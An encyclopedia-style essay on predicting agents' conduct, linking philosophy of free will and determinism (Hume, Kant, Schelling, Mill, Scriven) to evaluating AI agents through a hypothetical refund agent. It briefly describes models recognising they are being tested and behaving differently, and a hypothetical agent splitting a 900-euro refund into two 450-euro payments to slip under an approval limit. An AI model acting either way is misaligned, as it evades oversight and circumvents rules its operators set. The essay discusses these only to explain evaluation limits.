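# Predicting the behaviour of intelligent agents: what reasoning, testing and observed conduct can show

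## What it means to predict an agent's conduct

To predict an agent's conduct is to say in advance what it will do or bring about. Philosophers long treated this as a question about human freedom, asking whether anyone could work out a free choice before it was made. Logicians and economists later proved results about predictors and the things they try to predict. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) now face a practical version of the question, because they must decide whether to release a system before seeing how it behaves in the world. One can predict conduct by reasoning from what the agent is and what it wants, or by testing the agent and watching it.

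The German Idealist F. W. J. Schelling (1775–1854) held that we know a free action only after it has happened. The American economist Thomas Schelling (1921–2016) made a different argument, about parties to a bargain or conflict who each have to guess what the other expects.

### Agents, and a refund desk

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* defines an agent, in general terms, as a being with the capacity to act. For prediction, a slightly narrower definition is more useful, in which an agent is a person or system that chooses actions in pursuit of aims. People disagree about whether software can have aims in the full sense. Many philosophers hold that an agent needs beliefs and desires, understood as inner states that represent the world. Daniel Dennett set a lower bar, holding that it is appropriate to credit a thing with beliefs and desires when doing so helps to predict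 its behaviour. On his view, any agent is somewhat predictable, because we would have no reason to call something an agent if its behaviour fitted no aims.

Suppose an online shop uses an AI agent to handle refunds. The agent is built on a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce more text. The shop has connected this model to its order records and payment system. The agent reads customers' messages, looks up their orders, and can then pay, refuse, ask for a photograph of the damage or pass the case to a member of staff. The shop has given it one firm rule, that a manager must approve any refund of more than 500 euros.

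Even with this simple rule, it can be unclear whether the agent has complied, because the same conduct can be described in more than one way. In an example from the philosophy of action, a person turns on a light and thereby alerts a burglar. This may be a single event, which the person intended under the first description but not the second. Similarly, if the refund agent answers a claim for 900 euros with two payments of 450, it has made two payments that are each below the limit, and it has also refunded 900 euros without approval. A prediction that the agent "will keep to the rule" has to specify which description counts, or nobody will be able to tell afterwards whether it came true.

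### Reasoning and experience

Knowledge is a priori if its justification does not depend on experience, and a posteriori if it does. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Priori and A Posteriori* gives "all bachelors are unmarried" as an example of a priori knowledge and "it is raining outside now" as an example of a posteriori knowledge. Predictions of conduct are seldom so easy to classify.

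In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (second edition, 1787), Immanuel Kant gives the example of a man who digs away the foundations of his own house. People say he could have known a priori that it would fall, because he did not need to wait for the collapse. Yet he knew only from experience that bodies are heavy and fall when they lose their support. Kant therefore reserved the term "a priori" for knowledge that owes nothing to any experience. Hardly any forecast of an agent's conduct meets that standard. Someone who reasons that a shop's refund agent will turn down a claim for 2,000 euros, because the shop has told it to, is relying on past experience of how such systems treat instructions. The forecast is a priori only in the looser sense that the forecaster has not observed this particular agent's conduct. Most of the argument about predicting agents concerns this looser sense.

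Observation can also overturn a conclusion reached by reasoning alone. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the case of a person who adds up figures in her head for a tax return, gets a different answer on a calculator and gives up the first one. Similarly, an engineer might reason that the refund agent cannot pay out more than 500 euros, then find a payment of 620 euros in the accounts. The engineer's reasoning therefore contains a false premise or a bad step.

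### Four things that people call prediction

The single word "prediction" covers four claims that differ in what they assert and in what would refute them.

| Kind | What the forecaster asserts | Question about the refund agent | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action prediction | The particular act that the agent will perform | A customer claims 620 euros for a broken coffee machine. Will the agent pay, refuse, ask for a photograph or call a manager? | The agent does something else |
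| Outcome prediction | The result that the agent will bring about, by whatever acts | Will the agent have settled this complaint by Friday? | The complaint is still open on Friday |
| Rate prediction | How often a kind of act will occur over many cases | In the next 10,000 claims above 500 euros, how often will the agent pay without approval? | A count well away from the forecast |
| Guarantee | That the agent will never do a certain thing under stated conditions | Will the agent never refund more than 500 euros without approval, as long as the shop leaves its software and instructions alone? | One exception |

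A forecaster who can predict every act can also work out how often the agent acts in a given way, but knowing the rate is not enough to predict each act. Suppose that an agent pays 70 per cent of doubtful small claims and that pure chance settles which ones. The shop can budget for the month with some confidence, but nobody can say whether the next claim will be paid. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a paper that sets out a research programme on forecasting how well and how safely AI systems will work, contains the arithmetic for a coin with the same bias. It uses the Brier score, which here is the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, so a perfect score is 0. The best possible forecaster says "70 per cent" every time and scores on average 0.7 × (0.7 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.7 − 0)² = 0.21. A forecaster who knows nothing and says "50 per cent"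 every time scores 0.25, so knowing the exact rate improves predictions of single cases only slightly.

An outcome can also be predictable when the acts leading to it are not. In another of the paper's examples, passengers in a self-driving car want to know whether they will arrive safely, and they may leave the route and the style of driving to the car. A company that asks a language model for a marketing speech hopes to be surprised by the wording, and needs to foresee only that the speech will follow the outline, offend nobody and sell the product. In such cases, the customer is partly paying for acts they can't predict. Conversely, the shop may know that its agent will ask for a photograph of the coffee machine but not how the dispute will end, because the ending also depends on the customer.

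A guarantee is a different sort of claim from the other three. Kant wrote that experience shows that a thing is so, but not that it could not be otherwise. At most, it lets us say that we have found no exception to a rule so far. A shop that has seen 10,000 large claims correctly sent to a manager has good grounds for expecting a low rate of breaches, but that record alone can't justify a guarantee that a breach will never happen. Such a guarantee requires reasoning about what the agent, or the machinery around it, is able to do.

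Such reasoning is sometimes easy to find. The shop could program its payment system to reject any transfer above 500 euros that lacks a manager's code. It could then guarantee that no such transfer will go through, even if it could not forecast anything the agent will attempt. But the guarantee would apply only to individual transfers, so the two payments of 450 euros would still go through.

Agents with the same average performance can differ in how predictable their failures are. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* describes six imaginary self-driving cars that each perform at 62.5 per cent overall. The success of one depends on how winding the road is, that of another on how foggy the weather is, and that of two more on both. The last two follow no simple pattern, and perhaps none at all. An owner who understands the first car can keep it off the roads where it does badly, but the owner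 of one of the last two has no such option. The paper therefore recommends looking for the conditions under which a system can be expected to work, its "validity envelope", rather than certifying that it works everywhere. A refund agent that made all its mistakes on orders in foreign currency would be far easier to manage than one that made the same number at random. Predictability is not enough to make a system good, however, since a system that always fails is also perfectly predictable.

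### What a system can do and what it tends to do

Forecasts of an AI agent's behaviour draw on two kinds of facts about it. *Capability* is what the system can do when it tries. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical account on which a system has a capability if and only if it would reliably succeed if it "tried", and separates competence, which is having the capability, from performance, which is showing it. *Propensity* is what the system tends to do when it has the choice. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) points out that a model may know how to teach someone to make a biological weapon and still refrain from doing so. Likewise, the refund agent may be able to send 2,000 euros to a customer with a sad story, but whether it does so is a question about its propensity.

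Capabilities and propensities call for different evidence. Repeated success is strong evidence of a capability. Failure is weaker evidence that the capability is absent, since the system may not have tried or the testers may have asked in the wrong way. A propensity can be observed only where the agent could have acted differently, and usually only over many cases.

Evaluators have concentrated on capabilities. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues (2026) tried to measure propensities with comparable rigour. They built a mathematical model and new tests for four propensities: risk aversion, introversion, a preference for red or blue, and ultracrepidarianism, the habit of giving opinions on matters one knows nothing about. Among systems of similar capability, differences in these propensities led to predictable differences in task performance. A follow-up, *A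 Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026), extends the method to further traits. Each test item has a lower and an upper bound on the trait, which suits traits such as caution, since either too little or too much can hurt performance on a task. The results support rate predictions for these traits, but further tests would be needed to show that the method also works for rarer and more serious conduct, such as breaking a payment rule.

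Evidence of either sort comes from testing, where evaluators choose the situations, or from deployment, where people use the system on real tasks. Nearly all useful assessments today are behavioural, meaning they characterise the system only by its outputs and actions. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* explains that this is because researchers do not yet understand how these models work internally well enough to judge their safety that way.

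An inference from test results to behaviour in deployment can fail in at least two ways. The mix of situations may differ, which researchers call distribution shift. For example, the shop might test its agent on invented claims in English and then open a branch in Portugal. The model may also recognise that it is being tested, or act as if it did, which is called evaluation awareness. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) had already judged that current tests were generally not sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour.

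### Limits in practice and limits in principle

A forecaster may fail because it has too little data, time or computing power. These are limits in practice, and they shrink as those resources grow. A limit in principle would remain for every possible predictor.

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* has a formula that helps to keep the two apart. In its simplest form it defines the unpredictability of a system as

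$$Q = \min_{\hat p \,\in\, F_b} \; \mathbb{E}\big[\,S(\hat p(V \mid i, s, u),\, v)\,\big]$$

Here *i* is the task, *s* the system and *u* the user. *V* is the feature of the result to be predicted, such as whether it is correct or safe, and *v* is its actual value. The forecaster's method, *p̂*, assigns probabilities to the possible values of *V*, and *S* is a penalty for inaccurate forecasts, such as the Brier score. *F<sub>b</sub>* is the set of all methods that can be carried out within a budget *b*, and *Q* is the average penalty of the best method in that set. *Q* can fall as the budget grows. If *Q* stays above zero even when the set contains every method that a computer could carry out, the remaining penalty is a limit in principle. For the biased coin, that limit is 0.21. According to the paper, it is zero for a system with no element of chance, although finding the perfect method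 would be intractable in practice.

In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814), Pierre-Simon Laplace described a predictor with unlimited resources. This intelligence knows, at one instant, all the forces in nature and the position of every being, and it is vast enough to analyse these data. For it, he wrote, "nothing would be uncertain", and it would see the future as it sees the past. Laplace thought the human mind would always remain "infinitely removed" from this intelligence, even as science moved towards it. His example of this progress was the comet that Edmond Halley recognised as the one seen in 1531, 1607 and 1682, and whose return he predicted for the end of 1758 or the beginning of 1759. Like the man with the undermined house, Halley did not have to wait for the event, because he could reason from general laws and past appearances.

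Laplace's picture conflates determinism and predictability, which philosophers now separate. Determinism is the thesis that the state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that happens afterwards. Predictability concerns what some predictor could find out. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism*, the two are not logically connected for finite beings like us. Mathematical work of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries showed that no finite intelligence could compute the actual future of a world like ours, and that even an infinite one could not if it were part of that world. Conversely, parts of a world where chance plays a role may still be highly predictable, as the shop's monthly budget is.

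A billiard table with a rounded obstacle in the middle illustrates the first half of this. Newton's laws fix the path of an ideal, frictionless ball, but each bounce off the obstacle magnifies any small difference in the starting direction. After several bounces, two balls that set off almost together are in quite different places. Laplace's intelligence knows the starting direction exactly, so it can still predict the path. A finite observer with finite instruments will always lose track eventually, so whether the limit is practical or one of principle depends on which predictors are allowed. Whether the motion looks random also depends on what the observer records. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it looks random to someone who writes down which quarter of the table the ball is in every thirty seconds, but not to someone who notes its position to within two centimetres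 ten times a second.

An AI agent might seem closer to Laplace's ideal than a person is, because its operator can copy the whole program, give the copy the same message and random numbers, and see what it does. This method is hard to classify as either reasoning or experience, since the operator has watched an identical copy but not the agent itself. It also depends on the customer's message, so an operator using it to predict next month's refunds would first have to predict what customers will write.

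Laplace applied determinism to people as well as to matter. He held that even the freest will cannot produce an act without a motive that determines it. If the will acted in one of two exactly similar situations but not in the other, its choice would be an effect without a cause. He also thought that the path of a single molecule of air is as certain as the orbit of a planet, and that the only difference is our ignorance. By the same reasoning, only ignorance keeps us from foreseeing what a free person will do next.

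## Philosophical arguments about free action: Kant, F. W. J. Schelling and Mill

Laplace reached this conclusion from physics, but the case for predicting free people can also be made from everyday experience, as the Scottish philosopher David Hume showed in 1748. In the chapter "Of Liberty and Necessity" in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding*, he describes a prisoner who has neither money nor influence and is looking for a way to escape. The prisoner considers his gaoler's character as well as the walls and bars, and decides to work on the stone and iron because they seem more likely to give way. Later, when soldiers lead him to the scaffold, he expects to die because he is as sure that the guards will do their duty as he is that the axe will cut.

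Hume concluded that people infer actions from motives the same way they infer physical effects from physical causes. They have seen one sort of thing regularly follow another, and they expect it to do so again. In his view, "necessity" means nothing more than this in either case. He defined liberty as the power to act or not to act as one's own will determines, and everyone who is not in chains has it. A gaoler is therefore free even though his prisoner can predict what he will do. Hume also explained why people sometimes act out of character. An obliging man who gives a rude answer may have toothache or have missed his dinner, and anyone who knew this would have been less surprised.

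Hume's example is a favourable case for prediction, because the gaoler has strong reasons to keep the door shut and the prisoner needs to predict only whether he will. The prisoner would have done much worse at predicting what the gaoler would name his next child. So the example supports the claim that some predictions about what free people will do are as safe as predictions about stone. Hume relied on analogy for his further claim that someone who knew enough could predict every action equally well. He argued that we suppose surprising weather has hidden causes, so we should suppose the same of surprising conduct.

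Kant made a stronger claim about prediction but rejected this account of freedom. In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), he imagines an observer who knows a man's whole cast of mind, including every motive, however small, and every outside circumstance that could affect him. The observer could calculate the man's future conduct "with as great certainty as a lunar or solar eclipse", yet Kant maintained that the man would still be free.

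Kant's argument starts from a theft. If earlier causes made the theft inevitable, the thief could not have left it undone, because nobody has power over the past. This is true even if the causes were the thief's own thoughts and desires, since those had earlier causes too. Kant compared this kind of freedom to that of a roasting spit, which also turns by itself once somebody has wound it up. He called it "a wretched subterfuge" to rescue freedom this way, and the complaint applies to Hume's definition. Kant instead argued that time belongs only to the way things appear to us. The thief as he appears is part of a chain of causes, but the thief as he is in himself is not in time at all, so nothing comes before his decision. The character he shows over a lifetime of acts is therefore his own work. For Kant, this is why we are right to blame him, and why he can reasonably repent of something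 he did decades ago.

None of this makes any difference to a forecaster, because nobody can observe the man as he is in himself, and each act we can observe follows from what went before. Kant and Hume therefore reach much the same conclusion about prediction. Kant did not claim that anyone has the insight that the calculation would require.

### History and what nobody can calculate

Ten years later, F. W. J. Schelling used the eclipse to argue that events we can calculate do not belong in history. In "Is a Philosophy of History Possible?" (1798; translated into Portuguese by Rodrigo Guerizoli as *É Possível uma Filosofia da História?*, 2004), he answered no to the question in the title. He took *Geschichte*, the German word for history, to mean the knowledge of what has happened, and asked which events belong in it. Histories mention the lunar eclipse that Columbus predicted in the Caribbean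 because it affected what people did, and it could do so only because they did not understand it. Once people learned to calculate lunar eclipses, the eclipses stopped being part of history. We still record volcanic eruptions, but we would not need to if we found the rule that they follow. An insect that lived for a single day might well record the sun's passage across the sky as a historical event.

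From these cases F. W. J. Schelling concludes that no object of history can be calculated a priori. Applied to people, this means that we can learn what they do only from the record of what they have done. In the English version in *Schelling's Philosophical Ethnology* (Depew, 2013), man has a history a posteriori only "because he has no history (a priori)". On this view, people make their history as they go along. F. W. J. Schelling therefore considers a philosophy of history a contradiction, because it would have to be an a priori science of something that by definition has no such science.

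If Kant's observer existed, it could work out human conduct in advance, as we do eclipses, and would not need historians. It is hard to settle whether F. W. J. Schelling thought such an observer impossible or only thought that we are not one, because he gives both answers in the essay.

F. W. J. Schelling gives a stronger answer by comparing history with nature. If all plants and animals developed from one original form, nature would seem to choose its directions freely, and we humans might never see why it took one and not another. But nature has laws, so finding the reason could not be absolutely impossible. Schelling reserves history in the true sense for cases where nobody, however much they knew, could even in principle determine the directions of a free activity a priori.

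A few pages later F. W. J. Schelling gives the weaker answer. He writes that everything we cannot determine a priori can become an object of history, even if it follows a mechanism, as long as we cannot see the mechanism. History shrinks as our knowledge grows, and we have a history at all only because we are limited. For a being outside us without this limitation, there would be no history, and what we experience as freedom would be strict necessity. This being has much in common with Laplace's intelligence. Schelling did not try to prove that it cannot exist. He wrote that a philosophy that begins from freedom must reject the idea, and that one that accepts it ends in fatalism. He therefore assumes the limit in principle. Someone who doubts that people are free in this sense will find no argument in the essay that they are unpredictable, beyond the observation that so far nobody has been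 able to calculate them.

He did think that we would lose something if we had complete foresight. He wrote that a state of perfect rationality would be boring, like a play whose characters are all perfect, or like Samuel Richardson's novels. This is a reason not to want complete foresight, but it doesn't show whether it is possible.

Two years later, in the *System of Transcendental Idealism* (1800), Schelling still held that man has a history only because no theory allows anyone to calculate in advance what he will do. But Schelling no longer thought that this ruled out a philosophy of history. History comes about, he wrote, only where "a single ideal is realized under an infinity of deviations", so the whole conforms to the ideal even though particular acts stray from it.

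Schelling's ideal was a legal order that would protect everyone's freedom and eventually unite sovereign states in a federation. *The Fundamental Notions in Schelling's and Habermas's Conceptions of History* traces his argument for it. People often notice that their actions have results they never intended, or that a plan fails although they willed it with all their strength, and they attribute this to fate or providence. Schelling took this feeling seriously. He argued that what a whole species achieves depends on the wills of all its members, so no individual can bring it about or prevent it, and a hidden necessity may shape the result while each person acts freely.

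If the *System* is right, one might predict the outcome of history without being able to predict anybody's acts, just as the passengers know that they will arrive but not by which route. F. W. J. Schelling did not go so far. He held that neither experience nor theory can prove that humanity will ever reach the ideal, and he called the belief that it will an "eternal article of faith" for people who act. In *The Concept of the History of Intelligence*, Paschalidis (2025) pictures two forces in the *System*, one pulling history towards the ideal and the other producing the deviations. Since nobody can measure either force, he concludes that no one can accurately predict where history will move or how long it will take. Without a date or a proof, a prediction of the outcome is closer to a hope than to a forecast. Other writers later looked for order in large numbers of free acts by counting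 them, an approach that is much easier to test.

F. W. J. Schelling compared history to a play in which all the actors perform their parts as they please and a sensible plot still emerges. In his version, the author exists only in the performance and the actors invent their parts as they go, so there is no script to consult. If the author had finished a script beforehand, the actors would only be reciting it, and someone with a copy could know every line in advance.

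The legal order allows a firmer kind of prediction. Schelling argued that it has to work "like a machine", which its makers set up for certain cases and which then operates blindly whenever one of them arises. If it did, citizens could know what would happen to anyone who broke the law without knowing who would break it. Real courts are less mechanical, and Schelling admitted that people put up with legal compulsion only as long as they see some advantage in it.

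F. W. J. Schelling's *System* describes another limit on foresight, this time on what agents can know about their own future work. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Schelling holds that artists know what they are doing while they produce a work but do not consciously determine what it turns out to be. A potter who follows a pattern for the hundredth time can predict what will come out of the kiln, but Schelling thinks nobody could predict a great poem even from complete knowledge of the poet's intentions, because the poem contains more than the poet intended.

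### Judas and the settled character

By 1809 Schelling had changed his account of what makes an act free, and this also changed the prospects for prediction. In *Philosophical Investigations into the Essence of Human Freedom*, he argued that a free act follows from the agent's own nature. In the translation that Depew quotes, "free is what acts only in accord with laws of its own being". Schelling rejected the idea that a free will could go either way for no reason, because choosing without a reason would be irrational and he saw no merit in having that power. He also rejected the idea that each act follows from earlier events as one billiard ball's motion follows from another's.

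F. W. J. Schelling wrote that neither Judas nor any other creature could have changed the fact that Judas would betray Christ, and yet Judas did it willingly and with complete freedom. The betrayal followed necessarily from what Judas was, and he was that way through a deed of his own. Each of Judas's acts expresses this deed, which Schelling, like Kant, placed outside time.

If this is correct, a person's past acts should be evidence of their later ones, just as we can tell from one page of a letter what the handwriting on the next will look like, because the same hand wrote both. On this view, the past acts do not cause the later ones. Depew explains that the source of free action comes before everything that happens in a life, so earlier acts do not determine it. F. W. J. Schelling describes children who show a bent towards evil very early, whom others expect to resist all discipline and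 teaching, and who grow up to do what people had foreseen. Everyone still holds them responsible. Kant had made almost the same observation about people who seem to be born villains. F. W. J. Schelling plainly accepts here that we can sometimes foresee free conduct, which he could hardly have done in 1798.

An act can be wholly fixed by someone's character and still surprise everyone who knew them, because how far we can foresee it depends on how much of that character the past has revealed. Judas is a good example. In the Gospels, the other disciples have travelled with him for a long time, yet when Jesus announces that one of them will betray him, they don't know whom he means. John's Gospel mentions that Judas kept the common purse and stole from it, but the narrator wrote this when the betrayal was already known, and a man who steals small sums will not necessarily betray a friend for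 money. Perhaps Judas had never been in a situation that would have shown whether he would.

A second difficulty is that people reform. Schelling allowed for this by holding that a bad man's later openness to good already belongs to the original deed that made him who he is. The theory can therefore accommodate both a lifelong criminal and one who repents at sixty, but we find out which he is only when he reaches that age. So the 1809 essay gives a reason to expect a person's conduct to be consistent, but it doesn't rule out any particular future. A forecaster who relies on someone's record must also assume that it already shows the whole character.

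Ermisch (2020), in *The Concepts of Negative and Positive Necessity in Schelling's Freiheitsschrift*, interprets F. W. J. Schelling's essay as ruling out deducing what a person will do from a definition. We can deduce what every triangle must be like from the definition of a triangle, without asking when or how it came to exist. Ermisch calls this "negative necessity", his own term, and argues that for Schelling it can only set out after the fact what an existing thing has made possible. Free will is his main example of the other kind of necessity, which comes from the existing being itself. On this reading, Aristotle's proof of a perfect and unchangeable first mover goes wrong because it binds a supposedly free God to a definition that humans wrote.

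### What reason can reach and what only deeds can tell

F. W. J. Schelling drew this distinction explicitly in his Berlin lectures of 1841–42. The King of Prussia had brought him to the city hoping he would end the influence of G. W. F. Hegel, who had taught that whatever is rational is also real. Nearly four hundred people attended the opening lectures, including Søren Kierkegaard and Mikhail Bakunin.

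The lectures divide philosophy into two parts. *Negative philosophy* uses reason alone to work out what things must be like if they exist. *Positive philosophy* starts from the fact that something exists and draws on what has actually happened. One member of the audience summarised the difference: "Reason teaches what things are, experience proves that they are." According to his report, reason can show what the world must be like if there is one, but not whether there is one.

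F. W. J. Schelling told his audience that nobody knows what is in another human being until that person speaks or acts, so we can know someone's intellectual and moral character only a posteriori. He argued that geometry doesn't need experience because nothing happens in it, whereas a free deed contains more than thought alone can discover. In his *Translator's Introduction* (2007) to the lectures, Bruce Matthews quotes him as calling the deeds of exceptional individuals "something that cannot be comprehended through reason alone". Matthews explains this by the difference between thinking and acting, since logic does not do anything and so cannot produce history.

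The weaker statement in the 1798 essay made the limit depend on how much we know, and allowed history to shrink as we learned more. The Berlin limit would remain however well we reasoned, because reasoning of this kind deals only with what is possible. In that sense it is a limit in principle, but it applies only to pure reason, and hardly any forecast relies on pure reason alone, as Kant's example of the undermined house showed. A forecast can draw on experience of acts other than the one it predicts. If a person's character becomes known through their deeds, someone who has seen a hundred of those deeds has the right kind of evidence about the next.

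Moreover, the difference between what a thing is and the fact that it exists applies to more than free agents. Reason alone cannot tell us that the moon exists, for example. Astronomers had to observe it before they could calculate eclipses, but they could then calculate them for centuries ahead. To show that we cannot predict people's deeds in the same way, F. W. J. Schelling would need to add that a person's earlier deeds and circumstances leave the next deed open. This does not follow from his division between negative and positive philosophy, and the story of Judas, whose deed followed from what he was, seems to count against it.

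F. W. J. Schelling's positive philosophy is mainly about God, and it does not offer a method of forecasting human conduct either. Thomas Buchheim, writing in the journal *Kabiri* (2020), describes how Schelling gathered evidence from the history of myths and religions and asked whether it makes God's existence more probable than not. The evidence bears on a hypothesis about who has been acting, and Schelling did not use it to predict what God would do next. Buchheim adds that Schelling left the Berlin introduction out of the final plan of his system, although people consult it more than any other text from his late period. He had come to prefer another way of deriving the system's basic principles, but he kept the division between negative and positive philosophy.

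### Engels against the division

The young Friedrich Engels, who reported the lectures so concisely, was also one of their fiercest critics. In *Schelling and Revelation* (1842), he worked from his own notes, which he had compared with other people's, and attacked the lectures from Hegel's side. He objected chiefly to the division itself. Philosophy had always tried to understand the world as rational, he wrote, and F. W. J. Schelling had now torn it apart into "a most unsatisfactory dualism". Engels thought Schelling put anything he could not derive by reason into the second part, which already held religious dogma. He also thought the first part contained very little, because so many things are possible that nobody could ever refute the claim that whatever is rational is possible.

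The first objection counts against F. W. J. Schelling's aims for positive philosophy. It is less effective against his division between negative and positive philosophy, since someone can hold that reason never proves the existence of anything and still have no interest in revelation. Engineers hold something like this when they calculate how a bridge would behave and then inspect it. The Hegelian alternative did not promise better forecasts either. In the preface to his *Philosophy of Right* (1820), Hegel compared philosophy to an owl that takes flight at dusk, because it always arrives too late to tell the world how it ought to be.

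Engels's second objection is partly right, because we learn almost nothing about whether someone will perform an act from knowing that it is possible. But reasoning about possibilities is more useful than he allowed, because it can also rule acts out, as any guarantee requires. It works only if we are right about what kind of agent we are dealing with, and we have to learn that from experience. A guarantee would therefore need both of the halves into which F. W. J. Schelling divided philosophy.

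### Whether being predictable makes anyone less free

In Book VI of *A System of Logic* (1843), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill restated the doctrine of necessity without appealing to a self outside time. His version, which he thought nobody need fear, was that if we knew a person thoroughly, and knew all the inducements acting on them, we could predict their conduct as surely as any physical event. Mill believed that everyone already accepts this in practice. We don't feel less free because our close friends are certain how we will act, and we might even be offended if they doubted it, since the doubt would suggest that they did not know our character.

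Mill thought that the word "necessity" had caused most of the confusion about free will. In common use it implies that something will happen whatever we do to stop it, as death follows if a person has no food or air. Other causes produce their effects only when nothing counteracts them, so a poison need not kill someone who has the antidote. Mill held that motives are causes of this second kind. Followers of the social reformer Robert Owen argued that a man cannot change his character because circumstances form it for him. Mill replied that the man's own wish to change it is one of those circumstances. An observer who knew about that wish would include it in a forecast of what the man will do, and the forecast would not stop the man from acting on the wish.

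Mill was modest about what anyone could predict. He compared the science of human nature to the study of the tides. People know the general causes of tides and can calculate their effects, but the wind and the shape of the seabed make the result at any one place uncertain. Predictions about individuals are even less certain, because we cannot foresee all the circumstances in which a person will find themselves.

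Mill's argument is a strong objection to F. W. J. Schelling's 1798 essay, which holds that a free activity is one that nobody could determine in advance, however much they knew. If a friend can be sure that you will return a borrowed book, and you return it freely, then unpredictability cannot be what makes an act free. A defender of the essay could reply that the friend is only confident and has not calculated anything. That is true, but it makes freedom depend on the small difference between high confidence and certainty, which seems odd for something so important.

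The objection is much weaker against F. W. J. Schelling's position of 1809. He calls Judas free because Judas acts from his own nature, and this doesn't require the result to be uncertain. He and Mill disagree about where that nature comes from. Mill held that character, like anything else, has causes, and that these lie in upbringing and circumstance. F. W. J. Schelling would have objected, with Kant, that a person whose character came entirely from outside is no freer than the roasting spit. Their dispute is about responsibility, and settling it would not change any forecast of what a person will do.

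*Compatibilists*, who hold that freedom and determinism can both be true, have built on Mill's point about reliable people. In *Elbow Room* (1984), Daniel Dennett uses the example of Martin Luther, who is supposed to have told his judges that he could do no other. Luther was taking full responsibility for his stand, not disclaiming it, and someone who knew him well might have predicted it. We admire honest people partly because we can count on them not to do certain things, such as steal, and it would be strange to think that stealing occasionally would make them freer.

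Some philosophers who reject compatibilism also accept that a predictable act can be free. Robert Kane argued in *The Significance of Free Will* (1996) that free people must have made some choices that nothing before them determined, typically when they were torn between two courses. Those choices shape a character, and later acts can follow from it quite predictably and still be free. They resemble F. W. J. Schelling's original deed, except that Kane places them within an ordinary life. If Kane is right, people should be hardest to predict when they make these choices, and their past conduct will be a poor guide because the choices help to settle what their character is. On Schelling's view, the character already exists, and we lack only evidence of it.

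### Agents without freedom

F. W. J. Schelling applied his argument to human beings and, later, to God, but not to animals. In 1798 he wrote that an animal never leaves its circle of activities and that a mechanism determines in advance what it will become. He admitted that what bees and beavers build seems to show something like freedom, but he called this an illusion. If we could see the animal's inner workings, he argued, nothing it made would appear accidental any more. He said much the same of clocks, and of a man who does nothing except eat, drink, mate and die, since in his view such a man has turned himself into a clock.

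The argument does not show that we can predict an agent without freedom. It shows only that nothing about such an agent would prevent a sufficiently well-informed observer from working out its conduct beforehand. According to the same essay, history depends on whether we can see a mechanism, not just on whether one exists, so somebody who cannot see inside the beehive still has to watch the bees. By this test, an unfree agent with hidden workings is in the same position as a volcano before anyone has found the rule of its eruptions, and we need to keep records of it just as we do of people.

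For the same reason, surprising behaviour does not prove freedom. A clock may ring at four in the morning because a previous owner set the alarm, even though its new owner has only ever heard it tick. The 1809 essay at least offers a reason why a free person's past and future acts should resemble each other, which is that one character lies behind them all. For the clock, any such reason has to come from its mechanism, and an owner who has never opened the case does not know whether the same rule produces both the quiet nights and the ringing.

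F. W. J. Schelling shared Laplace's assumption that someone could calculate the behaviour of any mechanism. He did not prove it, and in 1798 nobody had the mathematics to check it.

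## Mathematical proofs that some agents cannot be predicted

In the twentieth century, philosophers and logicians found mechanisms that make any prediction of their behaviour false if it is announced to them. Some are very simple. Suppose a lamp is connected to a keyboard so that it lights up when someone types "dark" and stays dark when someone types "lit". Anyone who has to type a prediction of what the lamp will do will get it wrong, even though the wiring is deterministic and easy to understand. Ismael, in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, calls this a counterpredictive device. She notes that it is not difficult to show that such devices are physically possible, and asks what would happen if Laplace's intelligence had to reveal its prediction to one.

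### Agents that learn the forecast

The forecaster could predict the lamp correctly by writing the prediction on paper instead of typing it. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, argued that secrecy does not always help. In one of his examples, an insurer turns down a driver with a very bad record. The insurer has not announced a forecast, but the driver can tell from the refusal that it expects another accident, and may prove it wrong by driving more carefully. A driver who knew everything in the insurer's files could work out the forecast even before the refusal arrived.

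Scriven's proof has a predictor, who tries to infer from a body of information which of several options a chooser will take. The information includes general laws and any skill that the predictor relies on, as well as facts about the chooser. The proof needs three conditions:

- The chooser is rational and could take any of the options.
- The chooser cares more about surprising the predictor than about which option he ends up with. If *u* is the value of a surprise and *ū<sub>i</sub>* is the value of option *i* when the predictor has foreseen it, then *u* > max *ū<sub>i</sub>* − min *ū<sub>i</sub>*.
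- The chooser knows what information the predictor has, and can work out everything it implies about the choice before having to make it.

Suppose the information implies that the chooser will take the first option. The chooser works this out and takes another one, so the information implied something false. True information therefore cannot imply that the chooser will take any particular option. People already knew that announcing a forecast may spoil it, but as Scriven wrote, "Secret predictions are still predictions; unmakable ones are not." His result goes further because the predictor has no correct forecast to keep secret.

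A predictor gains nothing by working out a prediction and then reversing it, because the chooser can work out the reversal too. A third person who knows what the predictor will say can do better if there are only two options and the chooser is not trying to surprise the third person as well. With ten options, the third person knows only that the chooser will avoid one of them.

Some critics doubted that anyone has the freedom the proof assumes. They argued that a person we understood completely could not do the opposite of what we foresaw. Scriven answered with an experiment in which somebody guesses aloud whether Scriven will turn his head left or right, and he turns it the other way. An all-knowing psychologist would also have had to predict left or right, so there is one chance in two that the guess matches the psychologist's prediction. After ten rounds, the chance that none of the guesses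 matched is 1 in 1,024. Scriven has then almost certainly defied at least one prediction that someone with complete knowledge of him would have made.

Scriven thought that such choices have causes that we could discover afterwards, so we can explain the choices even though we could not predict them. F. W. J. Schelling had said something similar about free acts in general. Scriven's claim is narrower, since it covers only agents who meet his three conditions. It does not depend on anything peculiar to human beings, and he pointed out that a programmer could easily make a computer contrary in the same way.

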